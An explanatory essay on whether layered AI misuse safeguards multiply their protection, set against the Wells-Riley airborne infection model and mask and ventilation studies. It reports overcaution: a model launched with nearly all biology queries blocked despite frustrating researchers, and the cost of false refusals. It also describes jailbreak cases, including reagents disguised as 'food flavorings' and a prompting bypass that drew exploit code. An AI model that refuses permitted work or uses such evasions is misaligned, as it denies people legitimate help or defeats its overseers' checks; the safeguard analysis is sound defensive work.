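# Do stacked AI misuse safeguards multiply their protection? The Wells-Riley infection model as a test case

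## What are stacked misuse safeguards, and why would their protection multiply?

A misuse safeguard is meant to stop people from getting harmful help from an AI model, such as working code for a cyberattack or advice on making a pathogen more dangerous. Developers of the most capable models stack several safeguards, each of which is called a layer. Every layer is imperfect, so the case for stacking depends on how their failures combine.

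Suppose a model has three layers and each, tested alone, lets through 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first layer passes 100. If the second layer works as well on those 100 as it would on all 1,000, it passes 10. If the third also stops 90% of the requests that reach it, it passes one. Together, the layers would then let through 0.1% of harmful requests, a hundredth of what each lets through alone.

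The arithmetic is correct if the second layer does as well on the 100 requests that got past the first layer as it would on the full thousand. But those 100 are not a random sample. They may be the most innocently worded requests, or the ones in a language that filters handle badly, or the work of somebody who has practised. If the second layer has trouble with the same requests, it will stop fewer than 90 of them.

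### The layers a request meets

Access limits come first, restricting who may use a model, or how much, through identity checks, rate limits and account bans. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations that want Mythos for work in those fields apply through a verification programme. OpenAI also chose to restrict access to the strongest cyber tools of its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and conceded that limiting the model's cyber abilities would hinder some legitimate defensive work.

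The next safeguard is the input filter, which checks the request before the model acts on it. OpenAI describes a simple one for its image generator, in which a monitor examines all the text and images that go into the tool and blocks generation if any of them breaks policy.

Refusal training is part of the model rather than a separate program. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model declines a broader range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This is sensible, but it means that how much this layer lets through depends on whether another part of the system has already flagged the user.

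A probe can run while the model generates its answer. It is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. Because the network computes them anyway, reading them takes very little extra computation.

An output classifier then checks the answer. It is usually a guard classifier, a separate model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a weakness in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Testers got the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both sides of the exchange. Successful jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards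 should prevent) fell by more than half in tests with human attackers, though compute use rose by 50%.

The remaining measures act after the fact. Anthropic combines automated detection with human review, and it kept the option of disabling its computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. Developers also patch bypasses once they are found. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor because weaker models could do the same things. A ban or a patch reduces the number of later requests that succeed but cannot take back an answer somebody already has, so it does not enter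 the calculation for a single request the way a filter does.

### Miss rate, product rule and false refusal

The miss rate of a safeguard is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. The joint miss rate of a stack is the share that every safeguard in it lets through. For three layers, the joint miss rate is always

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂|₁ × m₃|₁₂

where m₁ is the miss rate of the first layer, m₂|₁ is the miss rate of the second layer on requests that got past the first, and m₃|₁₂ is the miss rate of the third on requests that got past both. Nothing in this line is an assumption. The product rule is the shortcut of using the miss rates that the safeguards show when tested alone, m₁ × m₂ × m₃. The shortcut gives the right answer when the failures are independent, which is to say when getting past one layer makes a request neither more nor less likely to get past the next. When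 safeguards miss the same requests more often than the product rule predicts, their failures are correlated, and the true joint miss rate is higher than the estimate.

Some published figures let us calculate how often a safeguard misses attacks that have already beaten the one before it. In Anthropic's tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only its built-in training, and 4.4% of the time once the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers was added. The classifiers therefore let through about 5% (4.4/86) of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Because that 5% is a rate on requests that had already beaten refusal training, it is valid to multiply it by 86%. The same classifiers might well miss a smaller share of ordinary, undisguised harmful requests, and using that lower rate in the product would overstate the stack's protection.

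For protection to multiply, the safeguards must also form an any-block stack, in which any one of them can stop a request. Many deployed systems include an escalation cascade, where a later safeguard checks only what an earlier one has flagged, so a request that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If two stages each miss 10% of harmful requests, the cascade misses the 10% that the first stage missed plus a tenth of the 90% it flagged, or 19% in all. An any-block stack would miss 1% if the failures were independent.

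In the newer system that Anthropic describes, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of probe and classifier. Because a flag from the first stage leads only to a second check, the developer can set that stage to flag generously and miss little. The design is attractive because it adds only about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the earlier classifiers. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. That is a strong record, but it doesn't come from multiplying the two stages' miss rates, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags.

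Every layer also stops some harmless requests by mistake. A false refusal is a harmless request that goes unanswered because of the safeguards, and false refusals become more common with each layer added to an any-block stack. If three layers each wrongly stop 1% of harmless requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop almost 3%. A developer could bring the miss rate to zero by blocking everything, so the miss rate means little without the false refusal rate.

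Anthropic tuned the Fable 5 classifiers to include a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches only something harmless. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch, and when they did, a weaker model answered in place of Fable. In biology the margin was so wide that Anthropic launched the model with almost all queries blocked, accepting that this would frustrate legitimate researchers.

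### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Defence in depth, an engineering term older than chatbots, means having multiple imperfect protections against a failure, so that a system stays safe when some of them fail. In nuclear power, the standard example, operators want a plant that runs reliably, but they also want surveillance systems and an emergency plan in case it does not.

The best-known picture of the idea comes from accident research, where the psychologist James Reason compared protections to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice stand for the conditions in which that protection fails, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health educators labelled the slices masks, distancing, ventilation and vaccines. The picture explains well why an imperfect measure is still worth having, but it doesn't show where the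 holes are. Using the product rule amounts to assuming that they are placed at random in each slice.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give figures for two extreme cases, using ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 and assuming that harm occurs only if all ten fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the probability stays at 10%, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing. Each layer's miss rate is the same in both cases, so a developer who tested each layer separately, however carefully, could not tell which case applied.

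Their paper is about alignment techniques, which are meant to keep AI systems from causing harm themselves, and not about filters against people who misuse them. The two partly overlap. One technique they examine, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer, and developers can also use it to train refusals. But Dung and Mai do not cover monitoring, and their analysis is theoretical. They compare seven techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of them. The arithmetic still applies to misuse safeguards, and it implies that a mediocre layer with unusual failures can add more protection than a better layer that fails when the others do.

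### How far developers rely on layering

Leading developers say that no single safeguard is enough. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with several safeguards, including refusal training, classifiers and retrospective analysis of misuse. It calls each one imperfect alone but says that together they make the model "very difficult to misuse", an approach it calls "defense in depth". It gives no joint miss rate for the stack, so it claims that combining safeguards helps without quantifying how much. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind appeals to the same principle for misuse risk in its published approach to technical safety.

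The jailbreak results in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card come from attacks on the bare model. OpenAI says they measure only "one layer of robustness" and that classifiers in the deployed product make a successful jailbreak much harder. The security vendor NeuralTrust, summarising the card for the earlier GPT-5.6, writes that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so the developer puts barriers all along the chain. This argument for multiplication differs slightly from the one about filters. An attacker who needs ten separate answers has to get past the stack ten times, and even a leaky stack may stop them at least once.

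Outside testers have found one safeguard making up for a weakness in another. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of the same OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One early version, with the separate biology classifiers off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening, although the preceding GPT-6 Astra had refused in a comparable set-up. Every version with the full production safeguards refused all the requests. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated version whose built-in refusals covered the whole benchmark.

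This is a very good example of the benefit of layering, since refusal training had nearly stopped working on the task and yet the full stack let no harmful answer through. It is also a little alarming, because anyone who tested only the complete product would not have noticed the decline in refusals, and a product-rule estimate based on the previous model's refusal rate would have been far off. The result comes from a single benchmark and cannot settle how often two layers fail on the same request.

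### Why compare this with airborne infection?

Researchers who study airborne infection have worked out when imperfect protections multiply. The Wells-Riley model estimates a person's chance of catching an airborne disease in a shared room from the dose, which is the expected number of infectious units the person inhales. A mask that removes half of the infectious particles halves the dose, whether the room is stuffy or well aired. Better ventilation reduces the same dose by its own factor, so the two factors multiply.

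In the Wells-Riley model, protection multiplies for physical reasons. Each measure removes a fixed fraction of whatever reaches it, and what is left is no harder for the next measure to remove. This makes the model a useful standard of comparison, because we can check whether a set of AI safeguards meets the same conditions. Applying the model to safeguards is an analogy, and each part of it needs testing. There are already reasons to doubt it, because harmful requests differ in how hard they are to stop, and the person who sends one can read the refusal, reword the request and try again.

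## How does the Wells-Riley model work, and which measures multiply in it?

The model takes its name from two pieces of work more than twenty years apart. In 1955 William Firth Wells, an American who studied airborne disease, published *Airborne Contagion and Air Hygiene*, which introduced the quantum as a unit of infectious dose. A year earlier he had begun an experiment at a veterans' hospital in Baltimore to show that tuberculosis could spread through the air. According to Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, the experiment used a chamber where 150 guinea pigs breathed air from a nearby tuberculosis ward.

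In the other work, *Airborne spread of measles in a suburban elementary school* (1978), Riley, Murphy and Riley analysed a 1974 measles outbreak in upstate New York. One girl in second grade infected 28 children in 14 classrooms, although 97% of the school's children had been vaccinated, many of them before their first birthday. The evidence pointed strongly to the ventilation system, which recirculated much of the school's air. From estimates of the physical and biological factors, they calculated that the girl gave off about 93 quanta a minute.

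A quantum is the amount of airborne pathogen that infects a person with probability 63%, not a number of virus particles. Drossinos and Stilianakis (2023), in *On modelling airborne infection risk*, show that converting infectious droplets to quanta depends on several other quantities, such as how many pathogens a droplet carries, how likely it is to lodge in the lungs, and how likely a pathogen is to start an infection once there. The unit is convenient because nobody has to know these quantities separately, but nobody can count quanta in a sample of air.

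Researchers therefore often use the model to infer the emission rate from past outbreaks, so the estimate includes some of the model's own errors. In *Practical Indicators for Risk of Airborne Transmission in Shared Indoor Environments*, Peng, Pineda Rojas and colleagues (2022) did this for Covid-19 and got 18.6 quanta an hour for an infectious person at rest, with an uncertainty range from 8.4 to 48.1. The rate also depends heavily on activity. *Systematic Review of the Key Factors Influencing the Indoor Airborne Spread* (de Crane D'Heysselaer, Parisi and colleagues, 2023) reports estimates of up to 970 quanta an hour for loud singing at a choir rehearsal.

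### From emission to dose

Suppose a room holds I infectious people and each gives off q quanta an hour. Together they add Iq quanta an hour to the air. Let c be the concentration, in quanta per cubic metre, and let Q be the volume of air that ventilation replaces with clean air each hour. The outgoing air carries Qc quanta an hour with it. In a room of volume V, the concentration therefore changes according to

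V × dc/dt = Iq − Qc

The concentration rises until as much leaves as arrives. At that point Iq = Qc, so c = Iq/Q. Somebody who breathes p cubic metres of this air an hour, for t hours, inhales c × p × t quanta. This is the dose:

D = Iqpt/Q

Doubling the emission, the breathing rate or the time doubles the dose, and doubling the ventilation halves it.

The derivation assumes that air is well mixed, with the same concentration everywhere. The formula therefore leaves out distance, and as de Crane D'Heysselaer and colleagues point out, a person ten metres from the infectious person is no safer in this model than someone one metre away. Real air is mixed less evenly. *Estimating COVID-19 exposure in a classroom setting* (Foster and Kinzel, 2021) compared the formula with a detailed airflow simulation for one classroom with forced ventilation and found a 29% error.

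It also needs the concentration to have settled. *Predictive and retrospective modelling of airborne infection risk using monitored carbon dioxide* (2020) traces this restriction to the form in which Riley and colleagues chose to publish their model. If the air starts clean, the concentration takes time to build up, and a person who arrives together with the infectious one gets a smaller dose. The correction, which Aganovic, Kurnitski and Wargocki (2024), in *A quanta-independent approach for the assessment of strategies to reduce the risk*, write out in full, amounts to replacing the time t by

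t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where λ = Q/V is the number of air changes per hour. At two air changes an hour, a six-hour day counts as 5.5 hours, which is a small difference. A one-hour lesson counts as only 34 minutes, so the simple formula nearly doubles the dose there.

### From dose to infection

The dose is an average, and people who inhale the same average dose do not all fare alike. To get a probability, divide the dose into a very large number n of tiny portions, each with a chance D/n of causing infection, and suppose that they act independently. The chance of escaping all of them is (1 − D/n)^n, which approaches e^(−D) as n grows. The probability of infection is therefore

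P = 1 − e^(−D)

This follows the Poisson distribution, which explains why a quantum is defined as the dose that infects 63% of people. At an average dose of one quantum, 37% of people (e^(−1)) receive no infecting particle and escape infection, 37% receive one, and 26% receive two or more. The extra particles in the last group cause no more infections, because a person already infected cannot be infected again.

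At low doses, hardly any of the pathogen goes to people who would have caught the disease anyway, so the probability of infection nearly equals the dose. A dose of 0.05, for example, gives a risk of 4.9%. At high doses, most of the pathogen goes to such people, and the curve flattens towards 100%.

The Wells-Riley formula assumes that pathogens arrive independently, but a large droplet can carry several at once. *Risk assessment for airborne disease transmission by poly-pathogen aerosols* (2020) shows that the formula needs generalising for that case.

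### Masks multiply

A mask on the infectious person removes a fraction of the quanta before they reach the room. A mask on somebody else removes a fraction of what that person would have inhaled. If the outward mask lets through a fraction f_out and the inward mask a fraction f_in, the dose becomes

D = f_out × f_in × Iqpt/Q

In the model, the uninfected person's mask stops the same fraction of the virus reaching it, however much the infected person's mask has already caught. If each mask stops half, a quarter of the dose gets through. If each stops 90%, a hundredth gets through, as Rothamer, Sanders and colleagues (2021) calculated for a university classroom in *Minimizing COVID-19 Transmission in High Occupant Density Settings*. Santoro, Larese Filon and Milotti (2024), in *An Easy-to-Use Tool to Predict SARS-CoV-2 Risk of Infection*, assumed that surgical masks stop 53% on the way out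 and 49% on the way in, which leaves 24% of the dose if both people wear one.

Even within the model, multiplying the mask factors can give the wrong answer, because people don't wear masks all the time. de Crane D'Heysselaer and colleagues describe a version in which each mask factor is an average over the day. If masks stop 90% in each direction and everybody wears one for half the time, each factor averages 0.55, and multiplying the two leaves 30% of the dose. But if the whole class takes its masks off at the same time, 1% of the normal dose gets through for half the day and all of it for the other half, which averages a little over 50% (ignoring the time the air takes to clear). The masks are equally good in both cases, but the dose is higher when the gaps in their use coincide.

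The effects of masks and ventilation also multiply, because the mask factors are in the numerator of the dose and the ventilation rate is in the denominator. In an example from Rothamer and colleagues, cloth-like masks of modest quality cut the risk about fourfold, increased airflow cuts it about twofold, and the two together cut it about eightfold.

The same goes for spending less time in the room or keeping quiet in it. Peng and colleagues ask whether halving the time is equivalent to doubling the ventilation, which public advice had left open. The two are equivalent in the simple formula, but in a real room halving the time works a little better, because doubling the ventilation does not double the total rate at which quanta disappear.

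### Removal rates add

Ventilation is only one of the ways in which quanta leave the air. An air cleaner can catch them, particles settle on surfaces, and a virus gradually loses its ability to infect. Peng and colleagues express each of these as a rate per hour and add them up:

λ = λ_ventilation + λ_cleaning + λ_settling + λ_decay

The total then replaces ventilation alone, so Q = λV. Two removal measures therefore do not multiply with each other. Suppose a room has two air changes an hour and no other removal. Adding three more brings the total to five and cuts the dose to 2/5, or 40%, of its original level. Adding another three brings the total to eight and leaves 2/8, or 25%, of the original dose. If the second upgrade had cut the dose by the same proportion as the first, 16% would remain.

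The second upgrade moves as much air as the first, but it does less good because the air is already cleaner and each cubic metre it removes contains fewer quanta. In general, if two upgrades a and b are added to an existing rate λ, the dose falls to λ/(λ + a + b) of its original value, which is always more than the product of λ/(λ + a) and λ/(λ + b). Multiplying gives the right answer only if we measure the second upgrade with the first already running. The second then leaves 5/8 of the dose that remained after the first, and 5/8 of 40% is 25%.

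The two masks are in series, so a quantum that gets through the first must still get through the second. A window and an air cleaner instead work side by side on the same air, so the window can't let out a quantum that the cleaner has already caught. This is true even though they work on different principles. Rothamer and colleagues note that a filter unit in a well-mixed room has the same net effect as more ventilation. If two filters sat one behind the other in the same duct, air would have to pass through both, and the fractions they let through would multiply.

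Because the rates add, any removal measure cuts the dose by a larger fraction in a poorly ventilated room. Peng and colleagues give typical ventilation rates of about 0.5 air changes an hour for homes, 2 for classrooms and 12 for hospital isolation rooms. If ventilation is the only form of removal, three more air changes an hour leave 14% of the original dose in the home, 40% in the classroom and 80% in the isolation room.

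Risk usually falls by a smaller factor than ventilation rises. Rothamer and colleagues put settling at 0.35 an hour and viral decay at 0.63, which together removed about as much virus from their classroom as one air change an hour, regardless of ventilation. When they raised ventilation from 1.34 to 5.05 air changes an hour, almost a fourfold increase, the risk only halved. Going from 5 to 10 cut it by a factor of 1.7. The reductions were smaller partly because of settling and decay, and partly because the one-hour class was too short for the concentration to level off.

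### A classroom, worked in full

In an example classroom of 200 cubic metres, one infectious pupil gives off 50 quanta an hour, everybody breathes 0.5 cubic metres of air an hour, the school day lasts six hours, and the room has two air changes an hour. These are ordinary figures. *Model Calculations of Aerosol Transmission and Infection Risk of COVID-19* uses a standard room of 180 cubic metres, with one infectious pupil present for six hours a day. Rothamer and colleagues use a breathing rate of 0.54 cubic metres an hour for students, and emission rates of 19 quanta an hour for a student who says little and 110 for an instructor who talks loudly.

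Two air changes an hour in this room is 400 cubic metres of clean air an hour, so

D = (1 × 50 × 0.5 × 6)/400 = 0.375

and P = 1 − e^(−0.375), which is 31%.

If the school raises the ventilation to five air changes an hour, the rate that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended in 2023, the dose falls to 0.15. If everybody also wears masks that halve both what the infectious pupil breathes out and what the others breathe in, the dose falls to a quarter of that, 0.0375. Together, the two measures cut the dose tenfold (2.5 × 4), and the risk is now 3.7%.

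The table also has the same room with a pupil who gives off ten times as much.

| Measures | Dose at 50 quanta/h | Risk | Dose at 500 quanta/h | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 31% | 3.75 | 98% |
| 5 air changes | 0.15 | 14% | 1.5 | 78% |
| Masks | 0.094 | 9% | 0.94 | 61% |
| Both | 0.0375 | 3.7% | 0.375 | 31% |

The 3.7% risk is for one pupil, and a school may care more about the whole class. Marshall, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The Wells–Riley Model Revisited II*, treat the number of infections as binomial, meaning that each susceptible person is infected independently with the same probability. With 24 susceptible pupils, a tenfold cut in everybody's dose reduces the expected number of infections from 7.5 to 0.9, but the chance of at least one infection only falls from practically 100% to 59%.

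### Saturation at high doses

In the right-hand half of the table, masks and ventilation again cut the dose tenfold, but the risk falls only from 98% to 31%. At a dose of 3.75, a pupil inhales several times what it usually takes to become infected, so much of the reduction only removes the excess. The girl in the 1974 measles outbreak gave off about 5,600 quanta an hour, more than a hundred times as much as the pupil in the first half of the table. In this classroom, the same measures would barely have reduced the risk from her, because a tenth of the dose would still have been about 4.

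Aganovic and colleagues find that going from two to four removals an hour lowers the risk of infection by at most 25 percentage points, whatever the emission rate. Doubling the removal rate halves the dose, so if the chance of escaping infection is y afterwards, it was y² before. The gain, y − y², is greatest when y is one half, which means the risk falls from 75% to 50%. The gain is small at very low emission, where there was little risk to remove, and at very high emission, where nearly everybody still gets infected. For measles, Aganovic and colleagues calculate a gain of about 23 points at a typical emission rate and practically none for the most infectious people.

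The multiplication therefore applies to doses and only approximately to probabilities. In the high-emission classroom, masks alone leave 62% of the risk and ventilation alone leaves 80%. Multiplying the original risk by both fractions predicts a risk of 48%, but the true figure is 31%. In the low-emission classroom, the same calculation gives 4.0% against a true 3.7%, which hardly matters. Both calculations err on the safe side by overestimating the risk, because the first measure lowers the dose to a level where the second has more effect on the risk. With two ventilation upgrades, however, multiplying their effects on the dose underestimates the risk.

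The curve also makes averages misleading. Suppose half of all infectious pupils give off no quanta and half give off 100 an hour. The average is 50, as in the worked example, but the average risk is 26%, lower than the formula gives for 50, because some of the heavy emitters' quanta reach people who would have caught the disease anyway. Marshall and colleagues prove that putting the average emission rate into the formula always overstates the average risk. Uncertainty about ventilation can have the opposite effect. If the room has one air change an hour on half of days and three on the other half, the average is two, but the average risk is 37%, higher than the formula gives for two, because the stuffy days add more risk than the airy days remove.

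### Fewer people in the room

The number of people in the room affects the dose only through I, the number who are infectious. If one infectious pupil is certainly present, sending half the others home leaves the risk for those who remain at 31%, because they breathe the same air for the same time. Peng and colleagues say this plainly, although occupancy limits were among the most common measures of the pandemic.

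The limits help for two other reasons. Normally nobody knows whether an infectious person is there, and a smaller group is less likely to include one. A smaller group also has fewer people to infect. Peng and colleagues call these "double benefits". Take a class of 25 in a town where 0.1% of people are infectious. The chance that the class includes at least one of them is 2.5%, and if it does, about 7.5 others will catch the disease. In a class of 13 the chance is 1.3%, and about 3.8 others will catch it. Nearly halving the class cuts the expected number of infections to about a quarter. (If the other pupils go to an identical room next door, they bring their own quarter with them, and the saving for the school is a half.)

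To compare rooms, Peng and colleagues combine everything that people can control into a risk parameter, H. Leaving out the correction for short events, it is

H = N × (r × f_out × f_in × t)/(λV)

where N is the number of susceptible people, r is how much more the occupants' activity makes them give off and breathe in than they would at rest, and λ counts only ventilation and air cleaning. If one infectious person is present and doses are low, H is proportional to the expected size of the outbreak. If nobody knows whether one is present, H is roughly proportional to each person's own risk. This is also why one's risk rises in proportion to the number of people in the room in *A guideline to limit indoor airborne transmission of COVID-19*, with no contradiction between the two.

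With Peng and colleagues' figures for a person at rest, the example classroom with 24 susceptible pupils has an H of about 1.7, which masks and better ventilation reduce to 0.17. Peng and colleagues advise keeping H far below 0.05, so the tenfold cut is not enough by their standard. This agrees with the earlier result that the chance of at least one infection is still 59% with both measures in place.

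Masks, time and occupancy all multiply in H, but a smaller group lowers H only if the airflow stays the same. Many ventilation standards set airflow per person, and H depends on the clean air available to each susceptible person. If a building manager halves the airflow because half the people have gone home, H does not change, but the dose doubles for anyone who shares the room with an infectious person.

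## Does the multiplication hold in real rooms?

To check whether the protection from masks and ventilation multiplies, researchers need measurements from the same room under four conditions: with neither, with masks alone, with ventilation alone, and with both. Few studies cover all four. The most useful ones use harmless salt particles instead of the virus and mannequins instead of people, so they test the model's predictions about dose but not about infection.

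### Measured inputs, calculated product

Rothamer and colleagues measured the inputs to the Wells-Riley formula. They placed 16 student mannequins at desks about two metres apart in a University of Wisconsin-Madison classroom, and one mannequin in the instructor's position. A light bulb beside each student mannequin imitated body heat. Tubes through the mannequins' mouths either released a fine salt aerosol or sampled the air.

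More than two metres from the source, the concentration varied by less than a factor of two. That is a fairly large error for a room whose air supply was designed to mix the air, but the uncertainty about how much an infectious person emits is at least as large. When the airflow rose 3.8-fold, the concentration at the instructor's position fell by a factor of 2.6, compared with the 3.2 that the well-mixed formula gives using the study's own figure for settling.

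The mask tests measured how many particles reached a mannequin's mouth with the mask on and off. A disposable procedure mask stopped only 16% of them, but 95% when a fitter, a frame that presses the mask against the face, closed the gaps. These figures imply that about 83% of the air had been going around the edges. Without a fitter, a surgical mask stopped 45% and a knitted cotton mask stopped 7.5%.

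They then put these numbers into the formula. Cotton masks with fitters cut the calculated risk by a factor of 1.81, better ventilation cut it by 1.87, and both together cut it by 3.4, the product of the two. Rothamer and colleagues call the two measures "synergistic" and "multiplicative", citing the equation as the reason. The equation multiplies the two factors, so it could hardly have given a different result. Their experiment supports the inputs, but they calculated the combined reduction rather than measuring it by counting infections.

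The same caution applies to their most striking number, a 371-fold reduction from procedure masks with fitters. It comes from squaring the fraction of particles that got through one mask (5%), which assumes that a mask filters outgoing air as effectively as incoming air. They checked this assumption for one mask and found it roughly true.

### A direct test with air cleaners

*Efficacy of Portable Air Cleaners and Masking for Reducing Indoor Exposure* (Lindsley, Derk and colleagues, 2021) came much closer to a real test. In a conference room with two air changes an hour, one mannequin breathed out particles for an hour while three others, a "speaker" and two "participants", breathed in. The team tested cotton masks on all the mannequins, two portable air cleaners in four arrangements, and the masks combined with each arrangement. They ran each experiment four times.

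The table gives average exposure as a percentage of exposure with no masks or cleaners. With masks alone, it was 28.5%. The third column multiplies 28.5% by the figure for the cleaners.

| Position of the two cleaners | Cleaners alone | Product with masks | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right, raised | 50.7% | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| Left and right, on the floor | 47.7% | 13.6% | 17.1% |
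| Front and back, on the floor | 44.8% | 12.8% | 11.2% |
| Centre, on the floor | 35.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |

In three of the four arrangements, the product is well within the scatter between runs. The Wells-Riley model also predicts the effect of the cleaners alone reasonably well. They added 5.2 air changes an hour to the existing two. For a one-hour event that starts with clean air, the model predicts that 42% of the exposure remains, and the measured values lie on either side of that.

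The exception is the arrangement with cleaners on the floor at the sides, and almost all of the discrepancy comes from one mannequin, participant A. Without masks, the cleaners cut participant A's exposure from 99.8% to 61.0%. With masks, the cleaners did not reduce exposure, which was 31.2% without them and 33.1% with them.

Coyle, Derk and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Ventilation, HEPA Air Cleaners, Universal Masking, and Physical Distancing*, found the same pattern in a similar room and offered an explanation. An unmasked person's breath travels forward under its own momentum. A mask breaks up that flow, so the room's air currents determine where the particles go. One of the cleaners drew the particles past Participant A, which sat between that cleaner and the source. Because the masks changed the path of the air, the cleaners' effect without masks did not reliably predict their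 effect with masks.

Masks can also make ventilation more useful. In Coyle and colleagues' experiments, every increase in ventilation reduced exposure when all the mannequins wore masks. Without masks, exposure fell only when ventilation went above four air changes an hour, partly because the speaker was directly in the path of the source's breath. They conclude that these measures "can interact in ways that are not always obvious".

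An experiment can also assume multiplication without testing it. Coyle, Derk and colleagues (2022), in *Reduction of exposure to simulated respiratory aerosols using ventilation, physical distancing*, varied masks, distance and ventilation in a small sealed chamber and fitted a regression to the logarithm of exposure. Effects that add on a logarithmic scale multiply on the ordinary one, so such a regression assumes multiplication unless it includes interaction terms. The team looked for an interaction between distance and ventilation and found none. They write that interactions with masks were "neither expected nor tested". They found that masks cut exposure by more than 77%, but their analysis doesn't show whether that figure stays the same as ventilation changes.

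### Infections in schools

Studies that count real infections are much less precise. Banholzer, Zürcher and colleagues (2023), in *SARS-CoV-2 transmission with and without mask wearing or air cleaners in schools*, followed 90 pupils in two Swiss secondary schools for seven weeks in early 2022. The classes first wore masks under a public mandate, then had no special measures, and then had air cleaners in two of the classrooms.

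After adjustment for ventilation and the number of pupils present, masks were associated with 69% fewer particles in the air (95% interval 42% to 86%) and air cleaners with 39% fewer (4% to 69%). Masks were also associated with much less transmission (odds ratio 0.19). The odds ratio for air cleaners was 1.00, but its interval of 0.15 to 6.51 is compatible with anything from a large benefit to serious harm. By the time the cleaners arrived, most pupils in one of the schools had already had the disease, so few infections were left to prevent.

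The study has no period with both masks and air cleaners, because mask-wearing ended before the air cleaners were introduced. If the separate effects multiply, 19% of the particles would have remained with both in use (0.31 × 0.61), but this prediction can't be checked with these data.

Coyle and colleagues also cite two similar studies of US schools, one in Georgia and one in Massachusetts. In the Georgia elementary schools, better ventilation and compulsory masks for teachers and staff were each associated with fewer cases. They warn that the Massachusetts schools may have differed in both mask compliance and ventilation. A school that takes one precaution seriously may well take the others seriously too, which makes it hard to separate their effects, let alone test whether they multiply.

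Peng and colleagues compared known Covid-19 outbreaks and found that the share of people infected rose with the quantity the model uses to compare rooms. This suggests that the model includes the right factors, but it is only weak evidence that their effects multiply, since many formulas that rise with emission and time and fall with ventilation would show a similar trend.

### Close to an infectious person

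The well-mixed model leaves out the concentrated breath that a person inhales when close to a speaker. *An integrated airborne transmission risk assessment model for respiratory viruses* (Henriques, Jia and colleagues, 2025) adds this to the dose from the rest of the room. It treats the breath as a jet that widens and draws in surrounding air as it moves. A metre from the speaker, the viral concentration in the jet has fallen by a factor of more than 100, but in most of the paper's scenarios it is still around 100 times the concentration in the room. Fifteen minutes face to face in a badly ventilated office can therefore give as large a dose as an eight-hour day in the same room.

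Ventilation can't do much about this, because the other person inhales the jet before the room's air supply can dilute it. *High efficacy of layered controls for reducing transmission of airborne pathogens* (Fierce, Robey and Hamilton, 2021) simulates the same problem in more physical detail. Its model follows particles through the jet and the room as they dry out, settle and lose their ability to infect, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Layered Controls Can Significantly Curb Exposure to COVID-19*.

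In the best-known result, distancing, masks for everybody and better ventilation together cut the risk of infection by more than 98% in more than 95% of the scenarios. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Brookhaven model suggests combining strategies can reduce COVID-19 risk by 98%* (2022), an infectious person speaks continuously indoors for three hours in these scenarios, which differ in the many uncertain quantities that govern transmission. The figure is a calculation, like the one by Rothamer and colleagues, but it does not assume that the air is well mixed. Four air changes an hour cut the risk by more than 70% if the speaker and the other person stayed at least six feet apart, but did little if they were close together. Ventilation therefore has no single factor that can be multiplied by a factor for distance.

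When a dose arrives by two routes, the two parts add, and a measure may reduce only one of them. In the hospital ward that Henriques and colleagues modelled, a nurse without a mask inhaled an average of 104 infectious particles, 95 from patients' exhaled jets and 9 from the room air. If better ventilation cut the room-air part to 40% of its original level, the total would fall only to 98.6, about 95% of the original dose.

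Suppose the patients wear masks that halve what they release into the room. Henriques and colleagues assume that a mask on the infectious person also practically eliminates the jet, because it breaks the breath's forward momentum and sends it upwards. Masks alone then leave 4.5 particles, or 4.3% of the original dose. Ventilation alone leaves 95%, so multiplying the two predicts that 4.1% remains when they are combined. The combination leaves only 1.8 particles, or 1.7%, because the masks remove the jet, which ventilation could not reach, and ventilation then acts on everything that is left.

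This agrees with Coyle and colleagues' finding that ventilation did more for masked mannequins. It also means that the effect of a combination depends on how people in the room are infected. In *Accounting for the long-distance transmission route*, a model of hospital infections, masks reduce transmission at both short and long range, ventilation only at long range, and hand hygiene only at short range. Atamer Balkan, Chang and colleagues (2024) simulated a restaurant in *The multi-dimensional challenges of controlling respiratory virus transmission in indoor spaces*, and also included large droplets and contaminated surfaces. They recommend combining measures that act on different routes, but stress that each route's share of transmission is hard to establish and varies from place to place. A factor measured in a restaurant may therefore be wrong for a classroom.

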